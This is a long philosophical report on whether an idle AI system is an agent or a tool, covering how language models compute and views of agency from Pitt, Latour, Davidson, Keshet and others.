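# Whether an idle AI system is an agent or an inert tool

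## What an idle AI system is, and what "agent" means

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Such models underlie assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Technology companies now market many systems that rely on them as "agents" because these systems can search the web, write code and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Yet a model does nothing when it has nothing to process. Most people would call a sleeping person an agent, but not a knife in a drawer. Whether an idle AI system is more like the person or the knife depends partly on how these systems work and partly on the meaning of "agent", which might be a thing that has a certain capacity or a thing that is currently using it.

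In this report, an AI system counts as "idle" only while its model is performing no computation.

### How a language model runs

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes step by step how text is generated by GPT-3, an OpenAI model whose basic design later models largely keep. Software splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. ("Elephants don't play" becomes five tokens.) It then converts each number into a list of 12,288 numbers that places the token close to others with related uses, and adjusts the list slightly to record the token's position in the sequence. The resulting grid of numbers passes through 96 blocks in sequence. In each block, an operation called attention weighs every token against the others, and a neural network then transforms the result. The final output is a probability for each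 of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. After "Elephants don't play", it may well draw "chess".

All of that is one pass, and it yields one token. The software adds the token to the text and runs another pass on the result. This repeats until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token, when the response "is essentially complete" (*Large Language Models*, 2026), or until the text reaches a maximum length. In *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a median of 6.70 milliseconds for each new token, or about 150 tokens a second, for a small model on an Nvidia H100 chip.

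A model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine what it outputs for each input, stay the same throughout a run. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a run leaves no trace in the system apart from the text it has produced. However, servers also keep a key-value cache during a run, which stores intermediate results for every token so far to save recomputing them on the next pass. The conclusion still largely holds, because the cache can be rebuilt from the text and the weights. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) describes how a server that runs short of memory can discard a request's cache and recompute it later.

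In a chat product, the model's input is the whole conversation so far, formatted like a script with tags showing who is speaking. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, point out that once the model has replied, it "effectively lies dormant" until the user sends more text. They add that the same is true on a much smaller scale when a busy data centre delays a reply partway through, since the model does no computation during the pause. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, notes that one could suspend the process between two tokens for any length of time without affecting the eventual output. A model can therefore be idle for a month, or for a few milliseconds in the middle of a sentence, and produce the same output. Anyone who thinks an agent ceases to exist when the computation stops must also decide whether it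 does so during those milliseconds.

Shanahan and Singler restrict their remarks to the commercial systems of early 2024 and note that later releases have changed somewhat. Much of what engineers have added since is in the scaffold, the ordinary software that calls the model, stores its notes and carries out its requests. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the usual loop. The model generates some reasoning and a request to use a tool, such as a search engine. The scaffold runs the tool and puts the result into the model's next input. This repeats until the task is finished or the scaffold reaches a set limit. Within each round, the model still runs token by token.

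### What exists when nothing runs

Several different situations count as idle on this definition. The simplest is a file of model weights on a disk. The file is a very long list of numbers, with no conversation or goal, and any copy is equivalent to the original. Shanahan, quoted in *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI*, describes a view of the underlying model as an abstract mathematical entity "only animated when deployed on physical computers". A prompt (the text or other input given to a model) can have no effect until somebody loads the file onto a machine.

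Once someone has loaded a model, its weights are in a chip's memory and the system can answer a request immediately, even if none has come. The chip still draws power in this state, so a warm chip is poor evidence that a model is running on it. Luo and colleagues measured this idle draw and found that, across their experiments, it accounted for between 24.4 and 46.2 per cent of the energy the chips used while serving requests.

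A conversation between turns has a history, which loaded weights alone do not have. The transcript is in storage, and the next reply will start from it. The transcript also makes the conversation this user's rather than somebody else's. The server may have kept the cache as well, though often not on the chip, because caches are large. *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling requests, gives 10 gigabytes for a single request of 64,000 tokens on one model. Systems therefore move many caches to the ordinary memory of a host computer. If the cache is gone, the next reply takes longer to begin, but little else changes.

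Another kind of idle system is a scaffold with a stored goal and a timer or other trigger that will start it. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports an overnight session of this kind. The software detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes and sent the model a fixed message saying so. The system then chose its own maintenance tasks from built-in routines, within preset limits. During the half hour before that message, ordinary code tracked the user's absence, and the model computed nothing unless something else had called it. Although only a timer is running, this idle state looks the most like an agent waiting to act.

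A model running on an empty input is not idle. Many models use a special token to mark where a text begins or where the prompt ends. Given only that token, a model will still generate one token after another until it stops in the usual way. It completes a computation without a prompt in the ordinary sense, so an argument that infers idleness from the lack of a prompt is missing a step.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 without giving them a task, but the models were not idle. The software called each model again as soon as it had completed a response, so the gaps between runs were brief. Every cycle also opened with instructions that described the system as an "autonomous, task-free agent" and invited it to explore.

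"Idle" can describe either a conversation or the model weights that produce its replies. Companies use the same copy of a model for many users. As Luo and colleagues explain, a single pass through the model processes a whole batch of requests, and requests can join or leave the batch between passes. In the records of conversational and agent traffic that they replayed, a pass processed 7 to 10 requests on average, and their tests went as high as 256. While one user is away, her conversation is idle, but the weights that will continue it are busy with other people's. The weights of a popular model may therefore hardly ever be idle, even though most of the conversations that depend on them are idle nearly all the time. Shanahan and Singler correctly stress that the content of each conversation is sealed off from the rest. However, Luo and colleagues note that the shared arithmetic varies slightly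 with the make-up of the batch, enough to change the length of a reply.

Engineers do not always use "idle" in the same way. *IdleSpec* (2026) uses "idle time" for the time an agent spends waiting for a tool's result in the middle of a task, and proposes having the model draft plans during that time. The task is then paused but the model is still running, so the system is not idle in the sense used here. Whether a system counts as idle therefore depends on which thing is the candidate for being an agent: a piece of hardware, the model as it runs on one conversation, or a thread of conversation that may pass between machines and even between models. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out these options in asking where a language model's mind would be, if it had one.

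### Agent and agency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* opens by defining an agent as "a being with the capacity to act" and agency as "the exercise or manifestation of this capacity". Someone who is awake and busy meets both definitions. An idle AI system is an agent by the first definition if it has the capacity to act, but by the second it shows no agency until it runs. These two results are consistent, just as a person can be a swimmer while on dry land.

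The definition makes being an agent depend on a capacity to act, but doesn't say what having that capacity requires. A file of weights might have it, or might only be able to become part of something that acts. The entry also describes considerable disagreement about what acting is. In a very broad sense, anything that changes something else acts on it, so agents are everywhere. Philosophers usually mean intentional action, which the standard theory explains by the mental states that cause it. Some hold instead that agency comes from a power to initiate action that no such account captures, and others allow for agents without any mental representations. A running language model might have one of these capacities without the others.

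Barandiaran and Almendros work from a definition meant to capture what earlier ones have in common: "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms". The word "doing" suggests that a system is an agent only while it is acting. Their fuller version describes an organization *capable* of regulating its interactions with its environment, which suggests that an agent can be idle. They may not have chosen either wording with this distinction in mind. Still, two people could accept the same account of agency and disagree about whether a system that is switched on but doing nothing is an agent.

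There is a more exact vocabulary for capacities that a thing has and is not using. A disposition is a property of tending to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, uses the stock example of a glass: its fragility is the disposition, striking it is the trigger, and shattering is the manifestation. A glass that nobody ever strikes is fragile all the same. The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) runs as follows:

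An object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if it were the case that C.

Let M be producing a reply and C be the arrival of a prompt. A loaded model meets the condition while it is idle, but a file on a disk meets it only if C also includes someone loading the file. A conversation between turns has a more specific disposition, to continue from its own transcript. For the scaffold with a timer, C may be just the passing of half an hour. The analysis has well-known counterexamples, but it is enough to show that an idle system has many dispositions. The contrasting term, "occurrent", describes what is actually happening at the time. Someone who has known for years that Paris is in France holds that belief as a disposition even while thinking about something else, and holds it occurrently only when the subject comes up.

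Dispositions alone don't distinguish a sleeping person from a knife. A knife is disposed to cut when someone presses it against bread, and it is the standard example of a tool, a thing that serves its user's ends and sets none of its own. An idle model therefore isn't an agent just because it has dispositions. At least one of them would have to be a disposition to *act*, rather than to be useful when somebody else acts. Barandiaran and Almendros draw a similar line between operations, which are defined from outside, and actions, which the agent performing them defines for itself. They class what language models do as operations. But they call the models "interlocutor automata", which is a reminder that a system could fail to be an agent without being much like a knife.

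### Whether it is an agent running, and whether it stays one idle

Whether an AI system is an agent when it runs and, if so, whether it remains one when idle are separate questions, but arguments about them are easy to mix up. The objection that a language model has no goals of its own, if sound, applies even in the middle of a task, whereas the observation that nothing happens between requests is relevant only when the model is idle.

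Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models are not agents even when running. On their account, an agent has to produce and sustain itself, generate its own norms, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. They find that running models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third, so an idle model would not be an agent either. They concede that a philosopher who defines the mind by the processing of representations would find it hard to rule such models out. By contrast, on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's instrumentalist view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, ascribing agency to a thing is appropriate when doing so supports successful predictions of its behaviour.

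| Agent when it runs? | Agent when idle? | Who would hold this |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Holders of a dispositional account (being an agent is having a capacity, in use or not) who grant that a running model acts |
| Yes | No | Holders of an occurrent account (there is an agent only while the right kind of activity is going on) who grant the same |
| No | No | Barandiaran and Almendros; those who take AI systems to be tools |
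| No | Yes | Nobody |
| Depends on the description | Depends on the description | Instrumentalists such as Dennett |

Nobody holds that idleness turns a non-agent into an agent, since an idle system has nothing relevant that a running one lacks. Idleness matters mainly to people who already accept that a running model acts, and some of their views are hard to classify. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that people talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which are virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation. A thread can plausibly outlast the gaps between turns, and *Where is the Mind?* presents persistence through a conversation as the main attraction of his view. If a quasi-agent counts as an agent, his view would imply that there is an agent both when the system is running and when it is idle. *Where is the Mind?* instead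 prefers to identify the individual with the model as it runs on a single conversation. Taken literally and applied to agents as well as minds, this means no agent exists while the user is typing.

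## The view that AI is a tool, like a knife or a gun

People who call AI a tool with no ends of its own deny that a language model is an agent, even while it is writing a reply. They see an idle model as a tool that is not in use. The best arguments for this view concern what a model lacks while it is running, though its inactivity between prompts makes the comparison with a knife feel natural.

### Whose ends a tool serves

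The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended a general version of the view in a 2014 paper that takes its title from the slogan "guns don't kill, people kill". The thought behind the slogan is that a gun by itself does nothing. It lies on the table until somebody picks it up, and whether the shot is murder or self-defence depends on that person. Pitt's thesis covers all artefacts: none of them contains values. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument before attacking it:

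1. If an artefact contains values in any non-trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values from the artefact.
2. People cannot identify values from artefacts.
3. So artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt supports the second step with an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses made the bridges over the Long Island parkways too low for buses in order to keep Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport away from the beaches. (Historians dispute the story.) Pitt asks his reader to look at the blueprint and point to the racism. It gives a height for the bridge and a depth for the roadbed, and nothing about the height makes it a value when the depth is only a measurement. For Pitt, a value is a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act,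 so any value here would be Moses's and not the bridge's.

Pitt's reasoning extends easily to a language model. Nobody can point to one of its weights and call it the wish to be helpful. By the same reasoning, any aims that seem to guide the model would belong to the people who trained it or the person using it.

Miller rejects both premises. Against the first, he argues that whether a value is present is a separate question from whether anyone can spot it. High bars between the seats of city benches keep homeless people from lying down, and they work so well partly because passers-by don't notice what they are for. Against the second, Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if nothing else reasonably justifies those features. Pitt's challenge to point to the value would also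 count against people having values, since nobody could find a person's kindness by inspecting her neurons one at a time. Failing to find an aim among a model's weights is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

But even if Miller is right about the bench, it is not an agent. It may embody its designer's hostility to rough sleepers without being hostile itself. The tool view therefore doesn't need Pitt's thesis, only the narrower claim that an artefact never has ends *of its own*. For AI, that claim requires a separate argument.

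### What a model lacks while it runs

In *AI is not an agent*, a short essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) distinguishes three ways of talking about AI, as a competitor, as a collaborator and as a tool, and defends calling it a tool. She argues that an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (roughly, regulating one's own conduct) and self-reflexivity (examining it), and that machines currently can do none of this.

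Margaryan gives no test for any of the four. Some systems already do things that look like the first and third, since a model in a scaffold can write a plan, call a tool and revise the plan when the result comes back. A defender of her view has to explain why this only looks like forethought. Much of her essay is about what AI *should* be, because she wants people to keep setting the purposes. Someone could share that hope and still think certain systems are agents.

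Keshet (2026) gives a fuller argument in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. He thinks moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency". A person who deliberately deceives someone is open to blame because the lie expresses a commitment, however bad, that she can defend or disown. If she hurts someone during an epileptic seizure, she is not open to blame, because the movement expresses no commitment.

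According to Keshet, commitment in turn requires that the agent be able to take its actions as its own, and that its thoughts be about something *for the agent*, a property he calls intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that shows 22°C lacks this property. Its reading is about the temperature only for the people who look at it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Keshet puts language models in the same class.

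The title of his paper refers to the random draw that selects each token. Because of this draw, the same prompt can produce different replies on different runs. Keshet argues that this randomness varies the replies without making the model their author, even though the variation can look like choice. He also denies authorship to reasoning models, which may generate several lines of argument and keep one. Because they select by likelihood, consistency or an external score, he thinks they never endorse the conclusions they output.

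Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, but the draw follows a long computation that makes "chess" a likely continuation of "Elephants don't play" and "anvil" an unlikely one. The real dispute is whether such a computation could ever amount to weighing reasons. Keshet says that it tracks statistical regularities instead. A functionalist, who holds that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, will say that it could do both, just as a brain can be described electrically while its owner has reasons. Keshet replies that matching inputs and outputs would not make a system's states meaningful to it. That works against someone who looks only at behaviour, but functionalists also care about how a system is organised inside, so against them the reply mostly restates the disagreement.

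Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He describes models that learn to predict the next token of existing text and says that training involves no sampling. Developers of current assistants add reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers and the training process adjusts the weights based on their scores. So more than the statistics of human writing has shaped a model's answers, though this doesn't show that the model owns them.

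Even if every premise of Keshet's argument holds, it shows only that language models are not *morally responsible* agents. A cat stalking a bird and a two-year-old reaching for a biscuit are both doing something, though nobody expects either to justify a commitment. The argument leaves open whether a model could be an agent in that weaker sense.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lay behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. On this view, the words "your ticket is booked" are marks that a user reads as a message. But the scaffold may still have paid for a ticket, and their conclusion about the words leaves unclear what to say about the purchase.

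### Harari's knife

The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the knife to argue the opposite case at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. A knife is a tool, he said, because its user decides whether to cut salad or murder someone. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he then called AI "a knife that can decide by itself" between the two. (Margaryan's essay replies to an earlier remark of his, on *The Daily Show*, that AI is an agent and not a tool.)

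Harari's reasons are that AI can learn and change by itself and that it can make decisions by itself. The first is doubtful for a language model in use, because its weights stay fixed until the company that trains it changes them, although stored notes can alter what it does next. The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026) quotes a further argument from the same talk: "if they can think, they are agents." Harari suggests that AI can already think well if thinking means putting words and other tokens in order. This definition is very undemanding, and Keshet would say that a system could meet it fully and still own nothing it produced.

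Decision-making is the stronger reason to distinguish AI from a knife. But Harari's example, the choice between making a salad and committing murder, is a choice of goals, and the person who types a request usually chooses the goal. The system mostly makes many smaller decisions about how to reach it. Harari's example therefore exaggerates what AI typically decides, although an ordinary knife doesn't make even those smaller decisions.

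Harari's wording also matters for idle systems. A knife that *can* decide has a capacity, which it would presumably keep while lying in a drawer. If Harari is right about AI, a system that nobody is using still has the capacity to decide, so it is more than a tool waiting to be used.

### The gun and the gunman together

Harari and Margaryan both assume that either the person or the thing decides. Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, rejected that assumption in the chapter *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* of *Pandora's Hope* (1999). He begins with two slogans, "guns kill people" and the National Rifle Association's reply that people do. Taken literally, the first means that the gun is the killer, and the second means that the gun is a neutral means of carrying out its owner's will. Latour thinks neither side can mean its slogan literally. Supporters of gun control mean that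 carrying a gun changes a person, and the NRA has to admit that the gun adds something, if only speed and efficiency.

Latour's own account starts with a person who has a goal, such as revenge, and can't reach it unaided. The person turns to a gun, and the two together form a new agent. If the pair pursues the person's original goal, the gun has served as a mere tool. If the gun's built-in script takes over, the first slogan is right. Latour considers a third outcome more common, in which a new goal appears that neither had before. For example, someone who wanted only to injure wants to kill once he has a gun in his hand. Latour identifies the actor as "a citizen-gun, a gun-citizen", rather than the gun or the citizen. He says that action in general is a property of associations, so it is the US Air Force that flies, not its B-52s.

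How far a gun changes its holder is partly a factual question, and the evidence for the Latourian claim is mixed. The claim fits Miller's own experience badly. He carried an M-16 for about three years of military service in a non-combat role, and says it felt like a heavy broomstick. He contrasts this with the experience of Geoffrey Canada, which fits the claim well. Canada carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that he would sooner or later pull the trigger.

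Latour adds that the gun changes too, and that a gun aimed at somebody is no longer the gun that was in the drawer. Applied to AI, his account would make the actor a person together with a model, and that actor would cease to exist whenever the person left. An idle model, like an idle gun, would then be a former or future part of something that acts. Latour calls anything that plays a part in an action an "actant", a term broad enough to include a trigger spring, so his account offers little help in deciding whether a model is more of an agent than a gun is.

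Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, agree with Latour that agency is not a property inside an individual. Unlike Latour, they see it as a status that people confer in their dealings with one another, and one that cannot be separated from accountability. They borrow a scheme from linguistic anthropology with two sides, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to act.

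Timaite and Castelle apply the scheme to six influential definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six include control and the design of behaviour. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes anticipation or any element of accountability, and only his treats agency as more than an individual's property. Timaite and Castelle then ask what people would have to do before AI agency made sense, such as whether a user would blame the system for a failure, or give it a gift and expect one in return. They think such questions still sound absurd, and conclude that there is a lot of talk about agents in AI but little agency. They also disagree with Latour's school about politics, because crediting things with agency can divert attention from the people who control them.

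Their objection counts against Harari and also against Margaryan, who treats agency as something that individual humans have and machines lack. But it has an odd result for idle systems. People still hold a man answerable for yesterday's broken promise while he sleeps, so a model with a similar social standing would presumably keep that standing between prompts, and its idleness would hardly matter. The drawback is that the status depends on who confers it. Timaite and Castelle say that models *are* agents for the researchers who test them for deception, but only for those researchers. Determining whether the researchers are correct requires another account.

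### The argument from inertness

Many comparisons of AI with knives and guns rest on a simpler argument: a gun does nothing until somebody uses it, which shows that it is a tool. By this reasoning, a language model is also a tool, because it too does nothing until somebody uses it.

The argument that an idle AI system is a tool, like a gun, works only if anything that does nothing until triggered is not an agent. By that principle, a person who sleeps until an alarm goes off is not an agent while asleep. Sleep may differ from a model's idleness in some important way, but then that difference, rather than inactivity, would explain why the sleeper is an agent and the gun is not.

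Activity is no better as a sign of agency, since a refrigerator runs all night and is still an appliance. An inactive object can also affect what happens. The barred bench does so by staying in place, as does a sea dike, an example Miller takes from the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes. We therefore learn very little about whether an object is a tool from whether anything is happening inside it.

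### How much the user leaves open

Tools might differ from agents in how much of the outcome the user determines. Someone who fires a gun chooses the target, the place and the moment. The gun adds a great deal of force, but the shooter's aim directs it. If the shot goes wide because the barrel is bent, the cause is a mechanical fault rather than a disagreement about the target.

A spring gun is a firearm rigged to a wire, so that whoever walks into the wire fires it. The owner may be asleep, abroad or dead when it goes off. He chose where to place and aim the gun, but he settled much less than a gunman does, because the victim's route determines who is shot and when. The trap doesn't choose the victim or the time either, since a burglar, a postman or a falling branch would set it off in the same way. So a device can operate with no user present, and with most of the outcome unsettled in advance,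 without being any more of an agent than an ordinary gun.

Suppose somebody types "book me a train to Lyon" into an assistant that can search timetables and pay. She has specified the city and the means of transport, but not the day, which of the city's stations she wants, whether she would rather save money or time, or whether she needs a ticket she can change. As with the trap, accident or outside circumstances will settle some of these details. For example, only one train may have seats left, or a random draw may favour one of two equally good departures. Defaults that a programmer wrote into the scaffold may settle others.

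A capable AI system also adapts its actions to its user's purpose. If her earlier messages mention a meeting in Lyon at eleven, a system booking her train will look for one that arrives before eleven, and if that train is full, it will try an earlier one. If the meeting were at three o'clock instead, the booking would change too. A spring gun can't adapt in this way, and fires on the postman however badly that serves its owner's purpose.

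A defender of the tool view can reply that all of this concerns only means. She chose the end, getting to Lyon, and a satellite navigation system also finds another route when a road is closed. The reply has some force, but means and ends are hard to separate in a request as loose as hers. A system that buys the cheapest ticket, with no refund, has ranked her money above her freedom to change her mind, a ranking she did not make. If it came from training, as it may have, the company's priorities have shaped her journey much as the designer's shaped the bench. Keshet denies that the ranking could ever be the *system's*, and counting the gaps in the traveller's request won't settle whether that is right.

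The measure has two further limits. It varies with the task, since the same model has almost no latitude when a user asks it to correct one misspelt word and a good deal when she asks it to arrange a holiday. It also doesn't match agency closely, even among people. A clerk told to book a second-class window seat on the 9.04 has almost nothing left to decide but is plainly an agent, while a lottery machine determines the whole result and is not one. The train case does show that a model can use the purpose of a request to fill gaps in it, which knives, guns and traps can't do. Comparing the model to a knife is therefore misleading, though a defender of the tool view could choose a better comparison, such as a navigation system.

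An idle model is not filling gaps in a request, so the claim that it differs from an idle gun is about what it would do if it received a loosely worded one.

### Who answers for the result

Much of the appeal of the tool view comes from what it implies about blame. Keshet concludes that the people and institutions that design, deploy and use language models remain responsible for what the models do. His argument depends on denying that models are agents of the relevant kind, but the conclusion could hold even if they were. Employers are responsible for much of what their employees do at work, and a dog's owner may have to pay for the sheep it kills, although employees are agents and dogs arguably are too. Timaite and Castelle cite legal scholarship suggesting that existing rules of vicarious liability, which make one party responsible for the acts of another, would still be relevant to an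 AI agent with no money of its own.

*Beyond Personhood* (2024) distinguishes causal from moral responsibility. Causal responsibility depends on whose action brought about a state of affairs. Moral responsibility depends partly on whether the agent had the control it needed to choose between the options. A gun is one of the causes of a shooting, but it can't apologise or pay damages, so Latour's claim that responsibility must be shared among all the actants is most plausible if he means causal responsibility.

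Calling AI a tool also doesn't settle *which* people should be held responsible. Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing", in which a company escapes liability by blaming its AI agent. Calling the AI a tool can also shift blame away from the company. The slogan about guns directs attention to the person who fired and away from those who made and sold the weapon, and *On Guns and other Devices* connects it with the NRA's opposition to gun control. A company whose assistant buys the wrong ticket could similarly say that its product is only a tool and that the customer should have been clearer.

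A person does not become less responsible for an outcome just because she decided less of it. The owner of the spring gun didn't choose the victim or the time, and most people would blame him for leaving both open. Someone who gives an assistant a vague instruction and a payment card also takes a risk with whatever she leaves unsaid. The company shares responsibility for that risk because it is better placed than she is to know how the model tends to fill the gaps.

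The owner of a spring gun is at fault before anyone touches the wire, while the gun is idle. Much the same could be true of a person who leaves a scaffold with a stored goal, a timer and access to her employer's bank account. If she leaves it on Friday and the model computes nothing until Monday, she has still been careless since Friday, whether or not the idle system was an agent over the weekend.

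## The dispositional view: being an agent is having a capacity

On a dispositional account, being an agent means having a certain capacity, so the scaffold left alone from Friday to Monday could have been an agent all weekend. People keep many capacities for years without using them. Someone who learned French at school and hasn't spoken it since may still be able to speak it. Applying the idea to an idle AI system requires knowing which capacity makes something an agent and what it takes to keep that capacity while doing nothing.

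### What an agent has to be capable of

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, gave the most influential answer. In 1963 he argued that an action is intentional when the agent's own reasons cause it. Suppose a woman wants to read and believes that pressing a switch will turn on the light. If this desire and belief cause her to press the switch, she acts intentionally. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, turning on the light also alerts a burglar. She alerts him unintentionally, but it still counts as her action because it results from something she does intentionally. Alvin Goldman held a similar theory. Michael Bratman and Alfred Mele later treated intentions as distinct from desires and beliefs, arguing that planning to do something involves more than wanting to do it and believing it possible.

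The same theory yields an account of agents. A being can act intentionally if and only if its internal organisation is such that certain beliefs, desires and intentions *would* cause the right movements in the right way. An idle being can qualify because the condition concerns what these states would cause. A woman sitting motionless in an armchair meets it if wanting a glass of water would make her go to the kitchen, even if she doesn't want one now.

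The phrase "in the right way" excludes accidents. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and realises he could loosen his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that he lets go. His desire and belief have caused him to drop the man, but he has not done so intentionally. An AI system could have a similar accident. If a user asks it to delete a folder, and the folder's odd name crashes a program that then wipes the whole disk, the folder is gone but the system has not carried out the request. Philosophers still disagree about how to define "the right way" for both people and machines.

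On the standard theory, an idle model is an agent only if a running model is one. If nothing in a running model counts as a belief, a desire or an intention, the idle model has no disposition to act on such states, so it isn't an agent either. Most defenders of the theory think that an agent must really have internal states with the right contents, and that it isn't enough that we can predict its behaviour well by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Davidson thought language was necessary for having such states, which doesn't make it sufficient, so a model's fluency would not have settled the matter for him. If a running model does have these states, an idle model with the same organisation also meets the theory's condition for agency, whether or not it has any goals before a prompt arrives.

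O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, gives a reason to define agents by their capacities even while they are acting. A bee that senses nectar may keep flying towards it even when something clearly blocks the way. O'Brien suggests that an intentional agent has to be more flexible than that. But people acting under a compulsion also repeat themselves inflexibly, and they are still intentional agents. She therefore requires only the *capacity* for flexible behaviour, which an agent may fail to exercise during an action.

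O'Brien also imagines a computer with states resembling beliefs and desires. In one situation there is an 80 per cent chance that it suppresses a desire its designer gave it and a 20 per cent chance that the desire drives its behaviour, so the designer has not directly determined what it will do. She doubts that this is enough for the computer itself to be in control. Defenders of the standard theory reply that a richer psychology would remove at least some of the doubt. Both sides are discussing an active computer, and whichever is right, being idle can't make the computer more of an agent.

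### Lower thresholds

Other accounts require less of an agent than Davidson's does. Chai and Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (University of Michigan, 2025, updated July 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: how far a system represents its surroundings, has goals, assigns expected values to its options, makes decisions, plans and monitors its own conduct, learns from the results, and does all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to anchor on a reef ranks low on these dimensions. So does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room and starts up from time to time to check for dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent.

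Their abstract defines agency as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. A footnote reserves "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture is capable of it. These definitions of "agency" differ, but the vacuum cleaner is an agent under both while it stands still between checks, because its architecture doesn't change when its motor stops.

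Chai and Railton give less credit to early versions of ChatGPT, which they describe as only reacting to prompts. They contrast these with systems built on GPT-4 that can check film times and reviews, take account of what a user likes, and buy a ticket. The later systems have tools and can take steps that nobody spelled out. Much of that difference comes from the scaffold. If the scaffold is what makes the system an agent, then the model and scaffold together remain an agent when idle, and loaded weights with no tools attached have a weaker claim to being one.

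In *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, AbuMusab argues that chatbots are social agents because of a single capacity, the ability to converse. This means giving coherent and relevant replies for a reasonable length of time, including to unforeseen remarks, and succeeding often enough. He suggests that about 70 per cent might be enough. He doesn't require beliefs or desires, and he cites a test of implied meaning as evidence that conversation is possible without them. Someone who answers a party invitation by saying that she has to babysit, for example, means no. GPT-4 interpreted such remarks correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 86.2 to 92 per cent for people.

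The test shows that a model can converse well, but it can't show that the model lacks beliefs, which AbuMusab only supposes for the sake of argument. He also assumes that AI systems are agents and argues only that some of them are *social* agents. Someone who thinks that a running chatbot is a tool can therefore accept everything he says about its conversation and still reject his conclusion.

AbuMusab adds a second requirement, that people treat the thing as a conversational partner. If everyone regarded chatbots as friendlier search engines, they wouldn't be social agents however well they talked. A comparison with money, which AbuMusab borrows from the philosopher Brian Epstein, explains how a new model could meet this requirement before anyone has spoken to it. A banknote fresh from the official printer is a dollar before anyone spends it, because people already accept that notes from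 that printer are dollars. Similarly, if people accept that anything able to converse is a social agent, a model qualifies before its first conversation and between later ones.

### When the trigger changes the thing

All these accounts define an agent partly by what it *would* do. According to the simple analysis of dispositions, a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) calls this analysis simple but false and credits the philosopher C. B. Martin with refuting it.

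Martin's counterexample is a live wire connected to a device that makes the wire go dead the moment a conductor touches it. The wire is live while nothing touches it, but it wouldn't conduct if something did, so the simple analysis wrongly implies that it was never live. Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if its own trigger would remove it. A critic may object that no device works instantly, so some current will flow first. Lewis replies by choosing an effect that takes longer, such as the flow of enough current to electrocute somebody, which a fast circuit breaker can stop partway.

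A language model's replies also take time, because it produces them token by token. Suppose security software erases a model from memory as soon as a prompt arrives from an unknown address. The model might produce a few words, but never a full answer. Its disposition to answer such prompts is finkish, and until one arrives, the model has that disposition just as much as an identical copy on a machine without the software.

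Martin's device can also work in reverse and make a dead wire live when a conductor touches it. An AI system could easily work the same way. Suppose a company keeps a seldom-used model on disk, and its software copies the weights into a chip's memory whenever a request comes in. A prompt would get a reply, but until one arrives, the chip is like the dead wire, because nothing in it could answer. The machine as a whole, including the disk and loading software, already contains everything needed to reply.

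Surroundings can also block a disposition without removing it. A fragile glass in packing material would survive a blow, but it seems no less fragile. Mark Johnston called the packing in such cases a mask, and Alexander Bird called it an antidote. *Unfinkable dispositions* explains that an antidote to a poison leaves the basis of the poison's power in place and interferes with what the poison does next.

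An output filter, a separate program that checks each reply and withholds those that break a rule, can mask a model's disposition in this way. The model still generates an answer that the user never sees, so the filter masks the disposition to answer the user but not the disposition to generate text. By contrast, a firewall that keeps prompts from reaching the model prevents the trigger, much as a locked cupboard prevents anyone from striking the glass.

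The simple analysis also attributes dispositions to things that lack them. Lewis, crediting Daniel Nolan, describes a man who hates styrofoam and tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears someone strike it. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Likewise, if a model has crashed and a support worker is typing answers by hand, prompts still get replies, though the model isn't disposed to give any.

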